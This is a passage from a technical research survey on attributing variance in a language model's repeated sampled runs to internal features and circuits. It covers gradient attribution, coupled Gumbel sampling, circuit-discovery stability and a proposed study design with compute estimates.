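| AttnLRP, fixed text | 83.6 | 64.0 | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| Integrated Policy Gradient | 84.6 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 |

Integrated Policy Gradient did best in every column, but by small margins. On MATH-500, it beat the next method by five problems. On AIME, the model solved six problems with this method and five after random neurons were strengthened.

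Another test gives better evidence that the choice of target matters. Li and colleagues set random groups of neurons to zero during generation and noted which groups reduced accuracy most when zeroed. The top 5 per cent of neurons ranked by Integrated Policy Gradient included 30 per cent of the neurons found this way for the Qwen model and 25 per cent for a distilled DeepSeek model. The top 5 per cent from the three fixed-text methods included only 6 to 9 per cent, hardly more than a random selection would.

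Most of these evaluations used greedy decoding, though the method attributes an average over sampled runs. In a separate test with sampling, strengthening the selected components raised the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct from 76.4 to 77.8 per cent on MATH-500, and from 25.1 to 32.6 per cent on AIME. This measure can rise without any change in average accuracy. For example, a model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average accuracy as one that always solves the first and never the second, but it will almost always solve both within eight attempts. The results therefore don't show how much the outcome probability changed.

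### Gaps between the method and the identity

In theory, the scores add up to the difference in expected reward between the normal model and one with the activations set to zero. The proof requires new runs from the altered model at every step between the two, but the formula used in practice takes runs from the unaltered model and only recomputes their probabilities.

The difference can be large. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the log-odds of the bad token, and the odds would be even without it. With the feature, the model takes the bad token in 88 per cent of runs and fails in 63 per cent. Without it, the model fails in 40 per cent, so the feature adds 23 percentage points. The working formula, without its division by the standard deviation, gives 13 points. In this simple case, that equals the activation multiplied by its gradient at full strength, so the ten steps add nothing. In practice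 they helped somewhat, raising accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.6 per cent with the plain gradient to 65.8 per cent.

In principle, researchers could reuse the old runs by weighting each one by its probability under the altered model divided by its probability under the original. For long runs, a few runs tend to get most of the total weight. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, 1,000 old runs give an estimate about as precise as 18 new runs of the altered model would.

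As written, the formula also connects each activation only to the next token. It leaves out the activation's direct effects on later tokens through attention. In the earlier example where suppressing a feature made method A both less common and less successful, the formula could miss part of the drop in success.

Rare failures are a problem too. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a group of runs provides no information when all of them succeed or all fail. For a prompt with a 1 per cent failure rate, 95 per cent of groups of five provide none. Adding more questions doesn't help explain one particular prompt.

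Li and colleagues were looking for components that support reasoning in general. The sets of neurons they found on different benchmarks overlapped substantially. The features they selected include one active during arithmetic and another active when the model starts to plan. Such features are probably active in both successful and failed runs. To study one point where runs diverge, a researcher would have to compute the scores for a single prompt, with many more than five runs.

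*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also uses rewards on sampled responses, but it does so to find which weight differences explain why two versions of a model behave differently. The outcome is again an average over runs, though the comparison is between models.

### Changing a feature and counting outcomes

The direct alternative is to sample many runs with and without a change to a feature and compare how often the outcome occurs. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they suppressed the reward-model features and counted messages about 9-1-1 and voting. The comparison includes all of the feature's later effects, whether through token choice or attention, and needs no linear approximation.

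The main drawback of direct intervention is the number of runs it needs. Suppose suppressing a feature lowers the probability of the bad token from 0.50 to 0.45, which lowers the error rate from 40 to 37 per cent. Estimating this difference with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 4,700 runs with the feature and 4,700 without it. Every further feature needs another 4,700 runs, whereas a gradient method can score all the features using one set of runs. It therefore makes sense to select candidate features with gradients and then test them by intervening directly.

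Like patching, the intervention can also push the network into states it would not normally reach. Taking the gradient at the actual activation avoids this, but following a path from zero does not. Li and colleagues tried starting the path from zero, the average activation and random noise. Strengthening the neurons selected from each starting point gave accuracies of 84.6, 84.5 and 84.0 per cent on GSM8K, respectively. Weakening them reduced accuracy to between 11 and 21 per cent for zero and the average activation, but only to 78 per cent for noise. A small gain from strengthening is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right components. The large falls are more informative, but some of the lost accuracy may come from general disruption to the network.

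### Pairing runs with the same random noise

Measuring an intervention's effect takes many runs partly because sampling is random. A run with the intervention and a run without it can sample different tokens and reach different outcomes even if the intervention does nothing. Researchers can reduce this noise by using the same random numbers in both runs.

A convenient way to do this is Gumbel-max sampling. At a temperature of 1, the software adds an independent random number g_v to the logit u_v of every token and picks the token with the highest total:

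next token = argmax_v (u_v + g_v), where g_v = −log(−log r_v)

and r_v is uniform between 0 and 1. This produces exactly the softmax probabilities. Suppose both tokens at the fork have a logit of 0 and their random numbers are 0.9 for the bad token and 0.4 for the good one. The model takes the bad token. Suppressing the feature lowers that token's logit by 0.2, and its total of 0.7 is still the highest. The choice changes only if the noise favoured the bad token by less than 0.2, which happens in 5 per cent of runs.

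If the intervention affects nothing else, the other 95 per cent of pairs are identical to the end. A standard error of 1 point then takes only about 320 pairs. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give the general relationship for two outcomes R and R′:

Var(R − R′, separate noise) = Var(R − R′, shared noise) + 2 Cov(R, R′, shared noise)

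Shared noise saves more samples when the paired runs succeed or fail together more often. In a comparison of two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, it reduced the number of samples needed on a set of computer science questions by 40 per cent. The reduction reached 75 per cent for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

Suppressing one feature may change a model less than the differences in any of these comparisons, but long runs lose the benefit of shared random numbers if the change affects many tokens. Even if the intervention changes only one token in a hundred, most pairs of runs diverge within the first 100 tokens. After that, the two runs apply the same random numbers to different texts, and their outcomes may no longer be related.

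### What one run would have been

With shared noise, we can also ask what a particular failed run would have looked like without a feature. The random numbers behind an existing text are usually unknown, so Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) sample numbers that could have produced it in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. At each position, they draw a total (logit plus noise) for the token that appeared, then draw lower totals for all the others. They subtract the logits to recover the noise and reuse it to generate text from the altered model.

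Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on several interventions, including an edit to GPT2-XL that moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome. In 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, only 55 per cent of the new versions mentioned Rome. Some also changed other details. One sentence had dated the museum's foundation to 1308 and named a founder, and the new version gave 1108 and a pope instead. Even on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the most precise edits changed 10 to 15 per cent of the text. They attribute part of this to small differences in token choice that accumulate as the model writes. So if a failed run succeeds after an intervention, the cause may be a side effect of the intervention rather than the feature's intended role.

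The answer for a single run also depends on the sampling procedure. If a new run reuses the original noise, Gumbel-max sampling keeps the original token as long as no other token's probability rises by a larger factor. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a token that was sampled when the probabilities were 0.6 for it and 0.4 for the alternative, and so must be sampled again when they are 0.7 and 0.3. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that reusing the noise always makes the observed token more likely in the new run.

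Other samplers don't have this property. In the earlier customer-support example, where each action has its own segment of the interval from 0 to 1, a random number of 0.82 leads to escalation. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of a lookup from 0.64 to 0.50, raises escalation from 0.20 to 0.30 and clarification from 0.14 to 0.18, and leaves denial at 0.02. The same random number now leads to a request for clarification, although escalation has become more likely. With Gumbel-max sampling, the agent would still escalate. Over many runs, both procedures give the same outcome rates and therefore the same estimate of how the feature affects the chance of failure, but they can give different results for whether the feature changed the outcome of a particular run.

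## Combining circuits from many sampled runs

Changing a feature and counting outcomes shows how much the feature matters for a failure, but not how the rest of the network produces the failure. To study that, a researcher could trace a circuit in each of many runs and combine the results. However, two traced circuits can differ because the network computed differently or because the tracing method gave different estimates of the same computation. Only a difference in the computation can help explain why the runs ended differently.

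As long as two runs have the same text, their activations match, so any difference between their circuits must come from the method. Once the texts differ, a difference between the circuits could also come from the model's computation, so the researcher needs to know how unstable the method is.

### How stable a traced circuit is

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as the estimation of an average. Their circuits consist of edges, which carry the output of one part of the network, such as an attention head, to the input of another. For an edge e, a text x and a corrupted version x_corr, the score S(e, x, x_corr) is the natural indirect effect of patching that edge. The circuit for a whole task depends on the average score

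μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)]

over all texts that belong to the task. Researchers estimate this average from a limited set of texts and keep the edges with the largest estimates.

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three tasks: making a verb agree with its noun, ending a sentence with the right person's name, and giving a later year than the one in the prompt. For each task, they made 100 datasets by drawing texts at random, with replacement, from the original set, and used each one to search for a circuit. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their edges.

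Part of this instability comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues were able to compute exact scores for GPT-2 small, and the standard deviation of an edge's score across texts was often about half the mean. Exact patching needs separate forward passes for every edge, so most studies instead use a gradient-based approximation called edge attribution patching. The approximation adds more instability, with a standard deviation that was often larger than the mean.

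Averaging should remove most of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 3 per cent of the mean. But small errors can still cause large differences between circuits when edges are kept only if their average exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, an edge that averages 0.101 in one dataset and 0.099 in the next will be in the first circuit and missing from the second.

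The researcher's own settings can matter even more. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each attribution graph with nine different settings. For Gemma-2-2B, the nine circuits from each graph had an average overlap of only 0.33, although they all described the same forward pass. Parekh then kept only the edges that appeared in all nine circuits. Copying the activations of the remaining nodes from one prompt into another moved the output towards the first prompt's answer. This shift was 57 per cent as large as the shift from copying every node that appeared in any of the nine circuits. For an equal number of random nodes, the figure was 20 per cent.

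*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variation. A circuit can change with a new sample of texts or a new phrasing, and one that works well on average can appear to fail badly on single texts.

CEAP is meant to make circuits change less between samples by better approximating each activation's effect on the output. The standard method moves the input in steps from the corrupted text to the clean one, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the activation's total change. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step, then adds the results. Suppose an activation rises by 3 while the gradient is 1, then by 1 while the gradient is 3. Its effect on the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. CEAP gives 6, while the standard method gives 4 × 2 = 8. Across samples of 1,000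 texts, CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as the standard method's or more.

The apparent failures on single texts are mostly harmless, because the usual measure divides the circuit's error by the size of the effect in the full network. If the circuit's effect is too large by 0.10, the error is 1,000 per cent when the full effect is 0.01, but only 14 per cent when it is 0.70. This could easily mislead a researcher at a fork where the change to be explained is small, so the plain difference between the two effects is a safer measure there.

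Repeating an analysis doesn't reveal every error, because a gradient approximation gives the same wrong score every time it runs on the same text. Researchers also have to vary choices that should not affect the result, such as the pruning threshold, and check some of the scores against real interventions.

### Several circuits for one task

Rephrasing seems to change the computation. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences that test verb agreement, built from several templates, and traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

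*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. Its conference abstract states that it is impossible. The experiments support only the weaker claim, because they show that a few models use several circuits, but not that listing them all is impossible.

Méloux and colleagues found that rephrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, with an average overlap of 0.80. This seems to conflict with the almost separate circuits that Wu and colleagues found. Perhaps averaging over many texts blended several circuits into one fairly stable mixture.

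*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis et al., 2026) avoids averaging by tracing one circuit per prompt. Its method, ACC++, explains why an attention head at one position reads from another. It splits the vectors at both positions into signals, each written in a particular direction by an earlier part of the network. It then removes the most influential signals until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method continues backwards from the parts of the network that wrote them. The circuit explains the attention weights that a standard attribution graph takes as given.

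The prompts were sentences such as "When Anna and Paul went to the shop, Paul gave a book to", which should end with "Anna". The researchers combined 15 wordings with two orders of the names, wrote 100 examples of each combination, and traced the circuit for every prompt the model completed correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2-2B, the groups were less distinct and matched neither name order nor wording well.

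Franco and colleagues summarise a group of circuits by choosing the one that is most similar, on average, to the others. Unlike an average, this is a circuit the network used on some prompt. The comparison works best if it includes the signals as well as the parts of the network they connect. In a later version of their work, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, the same parts often appeared in the circuits for several languages but received different signals in each.

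These circuits come from different prompts, and all of them led to correct answers, so they don't show that a model switches mechanisms between runs of the same prompt. But they make it plausible, because two runs have different texts after they fork, and in these experiments a change of wording sometimes changed the circuit.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model often writes a wrong total at the end of a calculation. In half of its runs, it first puts the numbers in a table, and feature A adds 2 to the logit of the wrong total. In the other half, it first writes the numbers out in sentences, and feature B adds 2. On average each feature adds 1, so the combined circuit contains both features, although no single run's circuit does. Suppressing A would help a lot in half of the runs and not at all in the rest, but going by the average, one would expect it to help a little in every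 run.

Averaging can even remove a feature from the combined circuit. If feature C adds 2 to the logit of the wrong total after a table and subtracts 2 after sentences, its average effect is zero, although it may be the main reason some runs fail and others succeed.

One solution is to record how a feature's score is distributed over runs. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does something similar for different phrasings of one fact, using a power mean:

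(average of Φ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Φ is the size of a feature's score for one phrasing. With ρ = 1/2, the power mean favours features that recur across phrasings, and with ρ = 2 it favours features that are strong in a few. If we used runs in place of phrasings, feature A, with a score of 2 in half of the runs and 0 in the others, would get 0.5 with ρ = 1/2 and 1.4 with ρ = 2. A feature that scored 1 in every run would get 1 with either value. But the method also discards any feature that changes in opposite directions for different phrasings. Applied to runs, this rule would remove feature C.

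Filtering for stability carries a similar risk. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a circuit-finding method to random subsets of the data and leaves out unstable components. The resulting circuits for image models and GPT-2 had up to 80 per cent fewer components. Filtering helps if the instability is noise, but a mechanism that a model uses in one run out of ten will also look unstable, and it could be the cause of the failures.

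Sorting the runs before averaging therefore makes sense. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples 32 responses to each of a set of competition problems and groups the wrong ones by their final answer. Another model then judges whether two responses in a group make the same basic error. Researchers could trace and combine circuits for each kind of error separately. Successful runs may need sorting too. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* identifies "fragile" successes, in which the model samples the correct answer even though another answer was more likely at the end of the reasoning.

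The finished account could follow *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which assigns different inputs to different simple algorithms. Inputs that fit none of them go to a trivial model that does not specify the steps between input and output. For repeated runs, the account might attribute half of the failures to one mechanism and 30 per cent to another, and leave the remaining 20 per cent unexplained.

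### Tools for comparing runs

Graphs from many runs contain thousands of nodes, and a researcher has to decide which play the same role. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. It computes an attribution profile for every neuron in a graph, which records how much each earlier token contributes to the neuron and how much the neuron contributes to the score of each likely next token. It compares the input and output parts of two profiles separately, then takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. The harmonic mean of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.32, while their ordinary average is 0.5, so neurons need to match in both respects to be grouped together. A language model then describes each group.

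In one experiment, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a prompt from a hurried user who has five pills left over and has forgotten which one to take next. The model sometimes recommends taking all five. The researchers traced graphs for about 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Then, on the original prompt, they suppressed or doubled the activity of one group at a time and sampled 50 responses for each change at a temperature of 0.7.

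| Change to the network | Harmful responses | Incoherent responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 5% |
| Suppress a group linked to pill safety | 88% | 21% |
| Double that group | 20% | 7% |
| Suppress a group that responds to "ridiculous" | 12% | 7% |
| Double that group | 90% | 13% |

The user had called the model's earlier advice "ridiculous". A previous study of the same prompt found harmful responses only 5.5 per cent of the time, but it used a different judge, so the measured rate may depend heavily on how the judge defines harm.

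Suppressing the pill-safety group and suppressing the "ridiculous" group have opposite effects, but the resulting rates of 88 and 12 per cent have the same variance, 0.106, which is about half that of the unchanged model.

Here the researchers measured outcomes over repeated runs of one prompt, but they did not trace graphs on those runs. Every graph ends just before the response begins, so the graphs can help explain the 28 per cent, but not which responses will be harmful. Comparing circuits across runs would also require changing the method, which sets the similarity of two neurons to zero if they never appear in the same graph. Two neurons that do the same job in different runs would therefore look unrelated.

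Runs of different lengths are also hard to combine because their tokens don't line up. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the network's activations over each turn of a conversation and train a sparse autoencoder on these averages. Each turn then has about 128 active features per layer, however long it is. The researchers traced a graph for a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive text. Over four layers, the graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, which the researchers then summarized by hand. They estimate that a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens would have about 128,000 candidate nodes with features for each token, compared with 5,000 with features for each turn.

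Der and colleagues studied fixed conversations, not repeated runs, but one of their examples suggests how their method might help compare runs. A model had said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, but the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged features included one for wrong answers to such puzzles, while the per-token features included digits and arithmetic but nothing about the mistake. If such a feature were active only in the failed runs of a prompt, it would be a convenient way to separate them from the successful ones.

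However, turn-averaged features distinguish texts less well than per-token features. In one test, a judge model was given a list of feature descriptions and had to pick the matching text from ten. It was right 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with the strongest per-token ones. The nine wrong texts were random, so ten answers to the same question would be harder to distinguish. Averaging also makes forks hard to see, because each token makes up only a thousandth of the average over a 1,000-token run.

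He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, compare the shapes of graphs instead of the features in them. They had Gemma-2-2B write short programs, traced a graph for each line, and recorded properties of each graph such as the number of active features, the influence of error terms and the density of connections. They then trained a classifier to predict from these properties whether the line was correct. Its AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while the alternatives they tried, such as the model's confidence, stayed below 0.60. On a language it had not been trained on, the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62.

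The way He and colleagues labelled the lines makes these results hard to interpret. They had GPT-4o judge each program and told it to count every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong too. Later lines are therefore labelled wrong more often. They also follow longer texts, which tend to have more active features, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell late lines from early ones. This could also explain why its AUROC rose to almost 0.92 for longer programs, although longer programs may instead give the method more information.

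In one case, suppressing a single feature fixed a faulty search program by making the model write "high = mid - 1" instead of "high = mid". He et al. do not report comparing repeated solutions to the same problem. Comparing lines at the same position in those solutions would control for both difficulty and length.

### A proposed study

None of these studies traced circuits in repeated runs of one prompt and then tested whether the combined account predicts how the runs vary. The design proposed below is meant to do both. It assumes an open-weight model with about 2 billion parameters and a maths problem that the model gets wrong on 40 per cent of runs. Each run has about 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences.

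1. Sample 200 runs and pick 20 at random. Picking equal numbers of successes and failures would distort how often each fork occurs.
2. Find the forks. Start with 30 continuations from every sentence of the 20 runs. Noise alone would make about six steps per run appear to change the chance of failure by at least 20 points, so take the ten largest jumps in each run and generate 200 new continuations from each side. For comparison, *FoE* (2026), a study of how easily correct solutions go wrong when resampled, used 100 per cut. Then narrow each real jump down to a token by repeatedly halving the sentence.
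3. Trace an attribution graph at each fork, with the competing tokens as targets.
4. Measure the noise in the graphs. Trace each one ten times with different values for settings that should not matter, such as the maximum number of features, and prune each trace in several ways. Suppress the 50 most influential features one at a time to check their scores.
5. Group the forks by the similarity of their circuits. Choose a representative circuit for each group and record how often runs pass through it.
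6. Use these circuits to predict the effect of suppressing particular features, write the predictions down, and test them on fresh runs.

The repeated traces separate real differences between forks from noise. If a feature's score at each fork is an average over r traces, then

real variance between forks = variance of the averages − (variance between traces of one fork) / r

If the averages of ten traces have a variance of 0.05 and the traces of a single fork have a variance of 0.10, then noise accounts for 0.01 of the variance in the averages (0.10 / 10) and real differences account for the other 0.04. The formula can't remove an error that all ten traces share, so the fourth step includes interventions.

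For a yes/no outcome, the total variance depends only on the error rate, so a useful prediction must cover where the variance arises as well as the error rate. In the earlier fork example, suppressing a feature that adds 3 to the log-odds of the bad token should lower the error rate from 40 to 13 per cent and the variance due to the fork from 0.09 to 0.016.

Researchers can test the second prediction without searching the fresh runs for forks. They cut each run just after the choice in question and generate the rest once more. The two outcomes, Y and Y′, are related only through the text and network state before the cut, so

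Cov(Y, Y′) = Var(V_t)

This is the variance already determined by the time of the cut. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error in this example would be about 0.005, small enough to distinguish 0.09 from 0.016.

The test would be more informative if researchers also suppressed random features of similar strength and made the same predictions from a single circuit averaged over all the forks. If the averaged circuit predicts the results equally well, sorting the forks into groups has not improved the predictions.

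The table estimates how many tokens the study would generate for one prompt. It assumes that continuations average 500 tokens, that each of the 20 runs has three real forks, and that the researchers test ten chosen features and ten random ones.

| Stage | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First runs | 200 × 1,000 | 0.2 million |
| Resampling from every sentence | 20 × 40 × 30 × 500 | 12 million |
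| Checking the largest jumps | 20 × 10 × 2 × 200 × 500 | 40 million |
| Finding the tokens | 60 × 5 × 200 × 500 | 30 million |
| Fresh runs, with 20 interventions and none | 21 × 2,000 × 1,000 | 42 million |
| Second endings for the fresh runs | 21 × 2,000 × 500 | 21 million |
| Total | | 145 million |

At 5,000 tokens per second, this would take one GPU about eight hours. The tracing time is less certain. Going by Parekh's figures, each graph takes about 3.5 seconds for short factual prompts on models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. At that speed, the 600 traces would take 35 minutes. If a prefix of several hundred tokens takes 100 times as long, they would take 58 hours. Parekh and colleagues skipped prompts of more than 550 characters to avoid very long contexts, so prefix length may be the main practical obstacle.

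The design also relies on a few forks accounting for much of the variance. If the 60 forks account for only a tenth of it, averaging gradients over many runs would be better, since it doesn't require the variance to be concentrated at particular tokens.
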